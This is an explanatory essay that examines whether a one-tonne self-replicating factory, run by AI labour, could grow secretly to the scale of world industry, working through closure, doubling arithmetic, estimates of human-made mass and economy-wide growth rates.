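# Could a self-replicating factory grow from one tonne to the scale of world industry without being noticed?

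## What a seed factory is and how the argument about it runs

A seed factory is the smallest set of machines that can build a copy of itself when given energy and raw materials. The original and the copy can then each build another, so the stock of machines grows as a population does. Mathematicians and engineers have studied such machines since the late 1940s, first as a problem in logic and later as a way to set up industry on the Moon. So far the idea exists only in designs and partial demonstrations.

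Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have revived interest in self-replicating factories. A factory cannot make the human workers it needs, but if AI systems could run the machines, it could produce everything required for its own expansion, including its workforce. Some writers conclude that a small seed factory could grow to the size of the world's industry, and that much of this growth could happen before other states noticed or had time to respond.

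### Seed, closure and doubling time

A seed factory would work like a seed potato, which a gardener plants in soil and which, with water and sunlight, yields several potatoes that can be planted in turn. The difficulty with machines is making the self-copying system small. A whole industrial economy can reproduce itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004) note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the factories of the United States must be able to make more factories, since that is where the existing ones came from. A single robot probably cannot copy itself, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes machines in a set of factories that make parts for one another and can copy themselves only as a group. How far an engineer could shrink that group is an open question.

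Closure is the share of a factory's parts, by mass or by kind, that it can make rather than buy in. Freitas and Merkle test for full closure by imagining the factory broken down into its components and asking whether the original factory could make every one. Their example of incomplete closure is the human body, which can reproduce but must get vitamin C from food, whereas most other vertebrates make their own. Engineers therefore call the parts a factory must get from outside "vitamin parts". Early studies of manufacturing in space arrived at 90 to 96 percent closure for particular products.

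Measuring closure by mass and by kind can give very different results. A factory that imports microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments may still score well by mass because they weigh little, even though they are among the hardest things to make. Closure also depends on what the factory is meant to produce. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal, timber and rubber and turned out finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete closure in car-making. But being able to make every part of a car doesn't mean a plant can make its own presses and furnaces, as a seed factory must.

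Besides parts, the factory needs enough energy in the right forms, and it needs control. A plant supervised from elsewhere still depends on outside information, even if it makes all its own parts. A 1980 NASA summer study split the question about parts into three: whether the factory can make all of them, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. Closing a gap usually means adding a machine, whose own parts may open new gaps, so higher closure tends to require a larger seed.

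Doubling time is how long a self-replicating industrial system takes to double its mass or capacity. Savings at 7 percent interest double in about ten years if the interest stays in the account. Similarly, a factory doubles only as fast as it turns its output into more factory. Ordinary industries also have doubling times. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot production doubles about every three years on average, but people and outside suppliers do much of that work, so the figure measures market growth and is little help in estimating how fast robots could build robots.

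### Why most of the growth comes at the end

A seed of mass *m* grows to *m* × 2ⁿ after *n* doublings. One tonne becomes 1,024 tonnes after ten doublings, a little over a million after twenty, and a little over a billion after thirty. After twenty of the thirty doublings, the system has about a thousandth of its final mass.

This happens because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier doublings combined, plus the original seed. One doubling before the end, the system is at half its final size; three doublings before, it is at an eighth; seven before, it is at less than 1 percent. These proportions are the same for any doubling time and final size.

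Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, used a much faster example, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints. He pictured a microscopic replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals and building one copy of itself every thousand seconds. Because each copy would also build copies, there would be more than 68 billion replicators after ten hours, rather than the 36 copies the original could build alone. After five hours, the bottle would hold about 262,000 replicators, or about four millionths of the final number.

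All of this assumes a constant doubling time, but shortages of some input would lengthen it and improvements in the machines would shorten it. Forethought expects it to shorten as robots become cheaper to make.

### From von Neumann to the "industrial explosion"

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on machine reproduction. He lectured on it in 1948 and 1949 and published an account in 1951. Many people thought it impossible in principle, and *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the published proceedings of the NASA study, lists their objections. One was that a machine can only make machines simpler than itself, just as no number of cars could build the assembly line that made them. Another was that a machine would need a full description of itself to build a copy, and that this description, being part of the machine, would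 also have to be described, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's design avoids the regress by using one set of instructions twice. The machine carries the instructions on a memory tape and first follows them to assemble a new body. It then copies the tape onto the new machine's blank tape without interpreting it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself. Finally, it switches the new machine on.

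In the kinematic model, the physical version of the scheme, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, tests whether it is the one the tape specifies, and either fastens it in place or throws it back. Von Neumann thought as few as eight kinds of part might be enough, among them a girder, a "muscle" and organs for joining and cutting. He put off the question of fuel. Freitas and Merkle record that nobody ever built the machine or even fully designed it.

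Von Neumann then turned to a version he could treat with mathematical rigour. At the suggestion of his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, he replaced the sea with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states and each changing according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He showed that a pattern in this grid could act as a general-purpose computer and build any pattern the grid allows, including itself. The work was unfinished when he died in 1957. Arthur Burks completed it, and it appeared in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, according to Sipper's bibliography of the field. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, von Neumann wanted machines that could carry out arbitrary useful tasks as well as copy themselves. This matters here because a factory that could produce only itself would give its owner little power.

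Von Neumann's machine finds free, finished parts in the sea around it, but a real factory has to begin with ore. The NASA team of 1980 planned one for the Moon, where human builders would be expensive and at risk. They proposed landing a 100-ton seed factory that would use only local materials and established processing methods to build copies that could also copy themselves. Much of their effort went into closure. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later lunar plan, starts with remotely operated equipment that cannot fully copy itself and raises closure from one generation of machines to the next. In its simple model, as little as 12 tonnes has to be landed over about 20 years, and the result is between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of industrial equipment, depending on the assumptions.

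Recent writing considers self-replicating factories on Earth. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The term is modelled on "intelligence explosion", the older idea that AI systems could improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to start later and run more slowly than the AI one, with early doubling times on the order of a year. Damon Binder reaches a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses the American government's tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast such an economy could expand if machines did all the work. He assumes no new technology beyond AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.

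Binder starts with an entire national economy, growing where anyone can see it. The forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* introduces secrecy. It discusses a claimed doubling time of about five weeks and adds that someone could make the first self-replicating machines in secret, so events could move quickly once others noticed.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The advantage that the growing factory is supposed to provide is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can meet this definition without going on to dominate the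 world. Bostrom uses a separate term, "singleton", for a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems.

Military superiority is the obvious route to such an advantage. In the same essay Davidson examines an economic route, in which a leading country outgrows all the others, without attacking anyone, until it produces more than 99 percent of the world's output. He deliberately leaves aside whether the others would use force to prevent it. Binder connects the two routes by arguing that military power depends on industrial capacity, and that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

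A small group would find it harder than a leading country to outcompete the rest of the world, because its rivals start with nearly all the resources. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, makes this argument in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a set of reading notes on Bostrom's chapter. He writes that new technologies usually spread and large groups then overtake small ones. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. In the discussion below the notes, he adds that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets seized than to succeed in seizing other people's.

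Secrecy is one answer to Christiano, because rivals cannot copy or confiscate a factory they do not know about. Bostrom, in Grace's summary, suggests that authorities might easily monitor very large AI projects but struggle to trace small ones designed to be secret from the start. A successful seed factory would begin small and end very large, so the argument depends on when it stops being hard to trace.

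### The argument in six premises

Put together from these sources, the case for undetected growth to decisive size runs as follows.

1. A small seed, of about a tonne, can build a copy of itself from raw materials and energy.
2. Only a few dozen doublings separate that seed from the scale of the world's industry.
3. Each doubling can be short.
4. During the early doublings the system gives off too little heat, light, trade or other outward trace for other states to notice it.
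5. By the time they do notice, too few doublings remain for them to act.
6. The resulting industrial capacity gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

The second premise is arithmetic, given a figure for the mass of the world's industry. The first and third are engineering claims, which depend on how much closure a tonne of machinery can achieve, how quickly machines can make machines, and whether some hard-to-make component delays all the rest.

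The fourth premise is partly about engineering, since a factory of a given size must use some amount of power and give off some amount of heat. It also depends on what intelligence services watch, how closely they watch it, and whether they recognise what they see. The sixth is about states, and requires a judgement about how much industrial capacity would let one actor overpower the others or put itself beyond their reach. That amount may be well below the capacity of all world industry, or above it.

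The fifth premise draws on all of these, and a formula makes it easier to handle. Let *T* be the doubling time, *D* the size at which other states discover the system, and *S* the size at which it becomes decisive. If growth is steady, the warning time is

*T* × log₂(*S*/*D*).

The premise holds if this time is shorter than the response time, which is how long other states need to act effectively after discovering the system. Suppose they discover it at a thousandth of decisive size, with about ten doublings to go. They have ten years if it doubles once a year, but a little under one year if it doubles every five weeks. The number of doublings left is simple to calculate and the doubling time *T* is an engineering question, but the response time depends on how governments behave when they learn of something alarming and are not yet sure what it is.

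## How many doublings lie between one tonne and the world's industry

The number of doublings that take a seed of mass *m* to a target of mass *M* is

*n* = log₂(*M*/*m*).

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of final to starting size, meaning the exponent to which 2 must be raised to equal that ratio. A trillionfold increase takes four times as many doublings as a thousandfold one, because a trillion is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000.

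The things people have made and still use, including buildings and roads, weigh about a trillion tonnes. A one-tonne seed would reach that mass after about 40 doublings. Vehicles, ships and machinery make up less than 2 percent of it, or at most about 20 billion tonnes, which the seed would reach after about 34 doublings. This smaller figure is a better measure of the scale of world industry, because a factory could rival the world's production without reproducing its houses and motorways. However, it is much harder to estimate than the total.

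### Weighing everything people have made

The figure of a trillion tonnes comes from *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020), which counts the solid objects that people have made and not yet demolished or taken out of service. The count excludes people, livestock, crops, rubbish, and the rock that miners dig up and leave. The total for 2020 is about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all living things, and most of it is concrete and gravel.

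Researchers estimate the human-made mass by adding up, year by year, the cement, gravel, steel and other material that went into lasting objects, and subtracting what went out of use. Krausmann, Lauk and colleagues compiled the yearly figures by tracing materials from extraction to waste from 1900 to 2015. Elhacham and colleagues extended them to 2020 by assuming that growth continued at the pace of the last five recorded years. The starting figure for 1900, about 35 billion tonnes, is rough because it leaves out everything built before 1820, but it's only about 3 percent of the present total. Elhacham and colleagues put the uncertainty of the human-made mass at 2 to 6 percent, which is less than a tenth of a doubling.

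Matitia (2022), in *Global end-use inventory of the anthropogenic mass*, estimated the total from inventories of objects, such as kilometres of railway or numbers of cars, multiplying each by the mass of material in a typical one. Her 23 classes of object add up to 66 percent of the bookkeeping total, give or take 33 percentage points. Even if the whole shortfall were an error in the bookkeeping, the number of doublings would fall by only 0.6.

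### Separating the machines from the buildings

Accounts kept by material don't show whether a tonne of steel is in a bridge or a lathe. *From extraction to end-uses and waste management* (Wiedenhofer, Streeck and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a model called MISO2, which follows 23 raw materials through the supply chain to 13 end uses in 177 countries. The model's total for 2016 is 1,093 billion tonnes. Roads, homes, other buildings and civil engineering account for all but 13 billion tonnes, and the remainder is spread across nine end uses, which comprise stationary and mobile machinery and some short-lived products.

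*Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) sorts human-made things by purpose and estimates that movable objects weigh about 17 billion tonnes, or 1.6 percent of the total. Land vehicles weigh about 3 billion tonnes, manufacturing machinery and devices about 2 billion, and construction machinery and devices also about 2 billion. The estimate draws on both MISO2 and Matitia's inventories, so its closeness to the 13 billion does not independently confirm that figure. The paper puts the uncertainty for most categories at more than a factor of three. With a factor of three either way, the manufacturing machinery could plausibly weigh anything from about 0.7 to 6 billion tonnes.

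The 17 billion tonnes of movable objects include furniture and family cars, which a seed factory would not need to match, but leave out factory halls and other fixed structures. Galbraith and colleagues estimate industrial and agricultural buildings at 127 billion tonnes by subtracting homes, offices, shops, schools and the like from the total for all buildings. They say this estimate could be wrong by at least a factor of two. Adding these buildings to the movable objects raises the count from 34 doublings to 37.

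*Material and Carbon Footprints of Machinery Capital* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the metal footprint of the world's machines was 7.3 billion tonnes in 2019, up from 3.3 billion in 2000. The paper uses tables of trade between industries to trace machinery purchases back through the supply chain to the mines, then adds up the footprints of all the machines still in service. This footprint is a different measure from the weight of the machines, though the two are easy to confuse.

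That figure is the metal used to make the machines, including any wasted in manufacturing. Jiang and colleagues had no reliable data on this waste and say the figure may overstate the stock. It also omits machines bought by households. The wider material footprint, which includes ore and other extracted materials, is 91.8 billion tonnes. Using that as the weight of the machines would wrongly add more than two doublings to the count for movable objects.

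| Target | Mass (billion tonnes) | Doublings from 1 tonne | Doublings from 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing machinery and devices (Galbraith and colleagues) | 2 | 30.9 | 24.3 |
| Metal used to make machinery capital (Jiang and colleagues) | 7.3 | 32.8 | 26.1 |
| Machinery and short-lived products (Wiedenhofer and colleagues) | 13 | 33.6 | 27.0 |
| All movable objects (Galbraith and colleagues) | 17 | 34.0 | 27.3 |
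| Upper figure for vehicles, ships and machinery | 20 | 34.2 | 27.6 |
| Movable objects plus industrial and agricultural buildings | 144 | 37.1 | 30.4 |
| Everything people have made and still use | 1,000 | 39.9 | 33.2 |

### Heavier seeds

A one-tonne seed is at the light end of published proposals. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a lunar factory that starts at 100 tons. Freitas and Zachary (1981) say it would need robots to mine the soil and pave the site, a chemical plant, sections for making and assembling parts, computers and a power plant. Starting at 100 tonnes instead of one removes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) suggests landing 10 tonnes and letting the factory grow to 100 before it copies itself. Growing tenfold takes 3.3 doublings whether or not the factory splits into separate copies.

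A heavier seed skips the earliest doublings, when the system would have been smallest, but leaves the later ones unchanged. Its builder must obtain the first 100 tonnes by ordinary means instead of by replication.

Some authors count generations, which can differ from doublings. *Are self replicating machines feasible* gives fewer than seven generations for a one-tonne seed on the Moon to reach 1,000 copies and fewer than 13 to reach a million. The same growth would take 10 and 20 doublings. The lower numbers fit a machine that builds two offspring per generation, so that the population triples. At that rate, one tonne would grow to 20 billion tonnes in about 22 generations. Tripling gets there sooner than doubling only if building two offspring takes less than about 1.6 times as long as building one.

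### Energy and money as yardsticks

Mass is easy to add up, but it doesn't distinguish a tonne of lorry from a tonne of precision equipment. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that all the world's aircraft weigh about 2 million tonnes. A one-tonne seed would pass that weight after 21 doublings, but the resulting factory would not necessarily be able to build an airliner.

Energy use comes closer to measuring activity. The world uses primary energy (the energy in fuels and other natural sources) at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Spread over 17 billion tonnes of movable objects, that is about 1.2 kilowatts per tonne. A one-tonne seed that drew power at this rate would again need about 34 doublings to match the world. One that drew 10 kilowatts would need 31, and one that drew 100 kilowatts would need fewer than 28. A working factory might well draw more than the average because it could run day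 and night, whereas most of the world's cars are parked at any given time.

Energy use is also an imperfect measure of industrial scale. Much of the 20 terawatts heats homes, moves passengers or escapes as waste heat from power stations rather than building machines. And two factories with the same power supply can produce very different amounts if one is more efficient.

Measuring output by value accounts for quality, because buyers pay more per kilogram for a microscope than for a girder. If the world's annual output is roughly 100 trillion dollars, a seed that adds 10,000 dollars of value a year would need about 33 doublings to match it, and one that adds 100,000 dollars would need about 30. But a factory that uses all its output to expand sells nothing, so any price for that output is a guess. Machines would also become cheaper as they became plentiful. And much of the world's output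 consists of services such as teaching and nursing, whose value is a poor measure of the capacity to make machines.

Using the book value of machinery instead would undercount machines that have depreciated but still work. Jiang and colleagues compared the machines still in service with the stock that remains after financial depreciation, and found that the physical stock was two to three times as large in Japan, the United States and Germany. Vehicles, for example, are expected to lose half their value by their fifth year, yet most run for longer. Using book value could therefore lower the count by as much as 1.6 doublings.

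*Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes through mapping the mass of US built structures* notes that the mass of the world's human-made things has doubled about every 20 years, almost exactly in line with inflation-adjusted output. However, that mass is overwhelmingly buildings and roads, so mass and output might not grow together in an economy that put nearly everything into machines.

### How little an error in the target matters

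Multiplying the target mass by *k* adds log₂(*k*) doublings, however large the target is. A threefold error, typical of the machinery estimates, changes the count by 1.6 doublings, and a hundredfold error changes it by 6.6. If the true figure were 200 million tonnes instead of 20 billion, a one-tonne seed would need 27.6 doublings, and if it were 2 trillion tonnes it would need 40.9. The masses in the table above differ by a factor of 500, but the counts in each column span only nine doublings.

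A shift of 6.6 doublings changes the total time by more than six years if each doubling takes a year, but it changes a count of 34 by only about a fifth. A hundredfold error in the doubling time would change the total time a hundredfold.

### From doublings to years

The table below shows how long a one-tonne seed would take to grow to about 17 billion tonnes, which is 34 doublings, if the doubling time stayed constant.

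| Time per doubling | From a 1-tonne seed (34 doublings) | From a 100-tonne seed (27.4 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 34 days | 27 days |
| One week | 34 weeks (about 8 months) | 27 weeks (about 6 months) |
| One month | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |
| One year | 34 years | 27 years |
| Three years | 102 years | 82 years |

Davidson and Hadshar expect early doubling times on the order of a year. At that rate, a one-tonne factory would take more than three decades to reach the scale of world industry. Getting there much sooner would require a doubling time that is shorter from the start or shrinks along the way.

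Small changes in the doubling time from one doubling to the next can affect the total time more than a large error in the target mass. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. All 34 doublings then take under ten years, and the last takes about 11 days. If each takes 10 percent longer instead, the total is about 245 years.

Assuming a constant growth rate can be misleading, as the history of the world's stock of human-made things shows. The stock has grown by about 3.6 percent a year since 1900, which doubles it about every 20 years. Forty doublings at that pace take 800 years, so projecting backwards would leave a single tonne in the thirteenth century, or in about 1330 by Galbraith and colleagues' estimate. But the Great Pyramid of Giza, which weighs about 6 million tonnes, was nearly 4,000 years old by then. For most of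 those 4,000 years, the stock must have grown by a small fraction of 1 percent a year.

To double its stock of machines, the factory must also replace those that wear out. Over the past decade, at least 80 percent of machinery investment in developed economies went on maintaining the existing stock, according to Jiang and colleagues. Replacement takes a much smaller share of output when the stock grows fast. If machines last ten years and the stock doubles every three, the number that wear out in a year is only about a tenth of the number built that year.

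The final doubling, which adds about 8.6 billion tonnes of machinery, shows how quickly the factory would have to build in the faster rows. Galbraith and colleagues put the net growth of everything people make, most of it building material, at 110 million tonnes a day. The factory would have to build at nearly eighty times that rate to complete the last doubling in a day, and at more than twice that rate to complete it in a month. Completing it in a year would take only about a fifth of that rate, although the product would be machines instead of concrete and gravel.

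## How fast today's factories could reproduce themselves

A factory's doubling time depends on how much capital it needs per dollar of annual output and how much of that output it can spare for expansion. Suppose an economy makes a single good, which serves as both machinery and raw material. Producing $1.00 of the good a year requires $1.00 of machinery. Production uses up $0.40 of the good as raw material, and replacing worn-out machinery takes another $0.05. The remaining $0.55 can become new machinery, so the stock of machinery grows at a rate of 0.55 a year.

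This is a continuous rate, like interest compounded at every moment instead of once a year, so after twelve months the economy is 73 percent larger. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, divided by the growth rate. That gives 1.26 years, or about 15 months.

Self-production time is the time a factory or sector needs to produce output equal to its own capital. In the example, it is one year if all output counts and 1.8 years if only the spare 0.55 counts. Doubling takes less than 1.8 years because the first new machines start work long before the second set is complete.

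The example leaves out people. According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Nearly all the spare output could go into growth only if machines also did the work, because otherwise the extra factories would have no staff.

### Many sectors growing together

Real factories need many different goods, and some take far more capital to produce than others. Suppose an economy has two sectors, steel and machines, and nothing wears out. Producing $1 of steel a year takes $2.00 of machines. Producing $1 of machines a year takes $0.50 of machines and uses up $0.50 of steel. Making $1 of machines a year therefore takes $1.50 of capital in total, with $0.50 in the workshops and $1.00 in the steelworks that supply them. The economy grows at 1/1.50, or 0.67 a year, and doubles in about 12 months.

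A workshop that bought its steel would grow faster. It would spend half its output on steel and use the other half, worth $0.50 a year, to expand a capital stock worth $0.50. It would grow at a continuous rate of 100% a year and double in about eight months, but only while someone else was expanding the steelworks.

For any number of sectors, the same accounting gives one equation:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

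Here *x* lists each sector's yearly output. For each dollar of a sector's output, *A* gives the goods used up, *D* the goods that replace worn-out capital, and *K* the capital required. Output exactly covers inputs, replacement and expansion at rate *g*, leaving nothing for consumption. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. It is the value of *g* for which the equation has a solution with every output positive, and that solution gives the best proportions. With one sector, the equation becomes 1 = 0.40 + 0.05 + *g* × 1.00, as in the first example.

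Measuring goods in dollars instead of tonnes doesn't change *g* as long as each entry in the list covers one kind of good, because changing the units rescales the supply of that good and all its uses by the same factor.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder works out this rate for the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts that gives the full calculation behind his one-year figure. He starts from the government's 2017 tables for 398 sectors and adds official estimates of the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He also includes the roads, waterworks and public power stations that private industry depends on, which raises the capital stock from about $27 to $34 trillion.

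He then replaces the workers with capital. In his central case, a robot body costs 30,000 dollars and, running nearly round the clock, does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips, together with its share of a data centre, costs 425,000 dollars and does the mental work of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way.

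Binder revised the robot and computing sectors on 9 May 2026 to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates. In the revised version, paying for robots and computing lowers growth from 0.85 to 0.79 a year when plants run at wartime intensity. If both cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from under 11 months to 18. In his later article, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

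How hard the plants work matters as much as what the robots cost. Binder uses four levels:

- current use, as American plants actually operate;
- full capacity, with no idle machines during the existing shifts;
- emergency use, with plants staffed day and night as in a war but still stopping for maintenance, tool changes and cooling;
- 168 hours a week, with no stops of any kind.

Each row of the table below adds one more cost to the row above, and the figures are growth rates per year.

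| Costs included | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With everything reinvested, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in about nine months at 168 hours a week. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two, since robots could service machines faster than human crews but could not eliminate stoppages. He also assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how much they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rates would be lower by about 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 at 168 hours.

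### Ore, fuel and unfinished buildings

Part of the allowance for mining and energy covers the decline in ore quality. As miners exhaust the best deposits, they must dig and crush more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper mines now work ore that is about 0.5 percent copper, and Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would push the poorest ore in use down to about 0.37 percent. Iron is much more plentiful. Poorer ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings of the economy.

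Oil is a more serious constraint, because building an economy four times the present size would nearly exhaust it. Binder's main results assume that replacing fossil fuels and mining poorer ores together double the capital the extraction industries need. In his separate calculation for an all-electric economy, at emergency use and before construction delays, the economy grows at 0.50 a year on nuclear power or 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 on fossil fuels. An all-electric economy would therefore take about a year and a half to double, or longer with delays.

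Ore depletion would hardly affect a seed factory for most of its growth. Even at a thousandth of the scale of world industry, the factory would add too little demand to change the quality of the world's ore. But its energy source would matter from the start, because if the factory builds its own power supply, that supply is part of its capital.

Delays reduce growth because a half-built factory ties up steel and cement without producing anything. In the third part of the series, Binder illustrates this with a single sector. If *a* is the growth rate without delay and *L* is the time between making a piece of capital and putting it to use, then

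*g* = *a* × *e*^(−*gL*).

The last factor appears because the capital entering service today comes from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. In the first example, where growth is 0.55 a year without a delay, a six-month delay lowers growth to 0.44 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 19.

The same delay slows a faster system much more, proportionally. Machines ten times as productive for their cost would double in number in under seven weeks if they could start work at once. With the six-month delay, doubling would take about four months. Further increases in machine productivity therefore shorten the doubling time less and less unless construction and delivery also speed up.

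Binder's example of the best current practice is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which was built in 168 days. He notes that most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout construction, so on average they wait about half the building time before the factory opens. His main results assume an average delay of six months, which corresponds to a building time of one year. If every factory were built as fast as Shanghai's, the average delay would fall to about three months, raising growth at emergency use from 0.66 to 0.70 before the mining allowance. Two-year projects would lower growth to 0.59. At these growth rates, even large errors in building times change the doubling time by only a few months.

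Binder later gave each sector its own delay, based on industry records and the fastest builds so far. This raised the rate from 0.63 with the simpler method to 0.68.

### Consumption, other countries and other methods

The last row of the table assumes that people consume some of the output during the growth instead of reinvesting all of it. Using a standard economic model of how much a society would save, Binder gets doubling times of 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years at 168 hours a week. In a simpler case from his August article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. A secret factory would have no population to support, so the rates with full reinvestment fit it better, at least until it begins to make weapons or goods for sale.

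American accounts could give an unusually high answer, so Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He set aside Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. The growth rate for the other 16 averages 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years, and ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. This calculation divides each economy into only 45 sectors. It gives 0.54 for the United States, compared with 0.61 from the more detailed American accounts, so the coarser data probably lower the other results too. China, the largest manufacturing country, is not an OECD member, so it is missing from the comparison.

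The agreement between countries is good evidence that the figure isn't a quirk of American accounting, but weaker evidence that the method is right, because every result uses the same assumptions. The American capital data also cover only about 70 broad industries, and Binder gives each detailed sector its industry's average. He describes the technical appendices as less polished than the main text and written with heavy help from AI models.

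Factories designed without human workers in mind might grow faster, even with existing technology. Today's methods use a lot of machinery to save expensive labour. Binder finds, in American tables going back to 1947, that the growth rate with free labour has more than halved as manufacturers replaced workers with equipment. Cheap robot labour would make some older methods attractive again.

Removing offices, payroll departments and other things that exist only for human workers brings his estimate to 0.88 a year, and he is more confident in this change than in the others. Better management, cheaper machines with shorter lives and more labour-intensive methods raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41. His overall range is 1 to 2 a year, or four to eight months per doubling, but he did not recalculate the cost of depletion for the new methods. Purpose-built replicators could differ much more from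 today's factories.

### What single plants can make

Data on individual plants can be used to check these accounts, though most published figures are in money and have to be converted to mass. In 2012 Industrial Info Resources reported an estimate that India would need $72 billion worth of plant and machinery to add 120 million tons of yearly steel capacity, or $600 for each ton a year. If such equipment costs $5 to $10 a kilogram, it weighs 60 to 120 kilograms for each ton of yearly output. A steelworks would then produce its equipment's weight in steel in three to six weeks.

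A contractor's list of steelworks equipment suggests a similarly short time. Karcel's *Technological Equipment* gives the weight of steel in parts of the Kardemir works in Turkey, including blast furnaces of 3,200 to 4,200 tons and a rolling mill of 8,000 tons. Sixteen items from 1998 to 2017 total about 41,000 tons. A steelworks producing a million tons a year would make that much steel in 15 days. The total leaves out concrete, furnace brick and equipment from other suppliers, so the complete works would take longer.

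A steelworks makes rails and bars, which somebody else must turn into furnaces and rolling mills, and that step is slower. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay by an engineer, begins with an ordinary machine shop whose equipment weighs 6,250 kilograms. It uses the weight and cost of the machines to estimate how many hours a machinist would need to duplicate the shop. In a comment on Binder's posts, the engineer puts the doubling time at about a year, not counting any gain from working round the clock. At that rate, the shop would make about its own weight in machines each year, whereas a steelworks makes many times its own weight in steel.

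The machine shop also depends on supplies, because it starts with steel and purchased electronics. The engineer thinks steel and lubricant could make up 98 percent of its weight. The rest would be "vitamin" parts, which only much larger factories could make.

Freitas and Merkle report that a robot plant that the Japanese company Fanuc opened in 1981 cost 38 million dollars, and that its owners expected it to produce about 70 million dollars' worth of robots and other equipment in its first year. At that rate, the value of its output would have matched its construction cost in six to seven months. But that value includes the motors and circuits the plant bought from suppliers, so the plant would have taken longer to add that much value through its own work. Fanuc planned to raise output to 300 million dollars a year within five years, partly by using its own robots, which implies doubling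 about every 2.4 years. That pace also depended on how many robots customers would buy.

Car plants handle a great deal of material, but the mass they handle is an even poorer guide to whether they could reproduce themselves. A plant that makes 250,000 cars a year, each weighing 1.6 tonnes, sends out 400,000 tonnes of product. Its self-production time by mass would reach one year only if its presses, robots and conveyors weighed that much. But most of the 400,000 tonnes arrives as sheet metal and finished parts, and the plant makes none of its own presses. The 168 days at Shanghai are a different measure, of how quickly a vast existing economy could put up and equip one more building.

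These plants are therefore consistent with an economy-wide doubling time of about a year, but they aren't enough to establish it. Like the workshop in the two-sector example, each plant can appear to reproduce itself quickly because its suppliers own much of the capital needed to make its products.

### From a whole economy to a small seed

Even an economy with every sector could not immediately grow at the von Neumann rate, because it has the wrong mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output, and Binder finds that it would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. Construction would rise from about 5 percent to 20 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 percent to nearly 7 percent.

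The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how quickly the United States could make this change while keeping consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals output could double within months, but power supply would take longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. At emergency levels of use and with no construction delays, electricity and other utilities double after 2.4 years and double again 1.4 years later. With a half-year delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

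Dismantling existing capital saves a few months at most, since much of it is housing and most of the rest is in use. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make capital goods can expand. Chip-making might slow growth further, but this is disputed, and the answer depends on the details of a few specialised industries.

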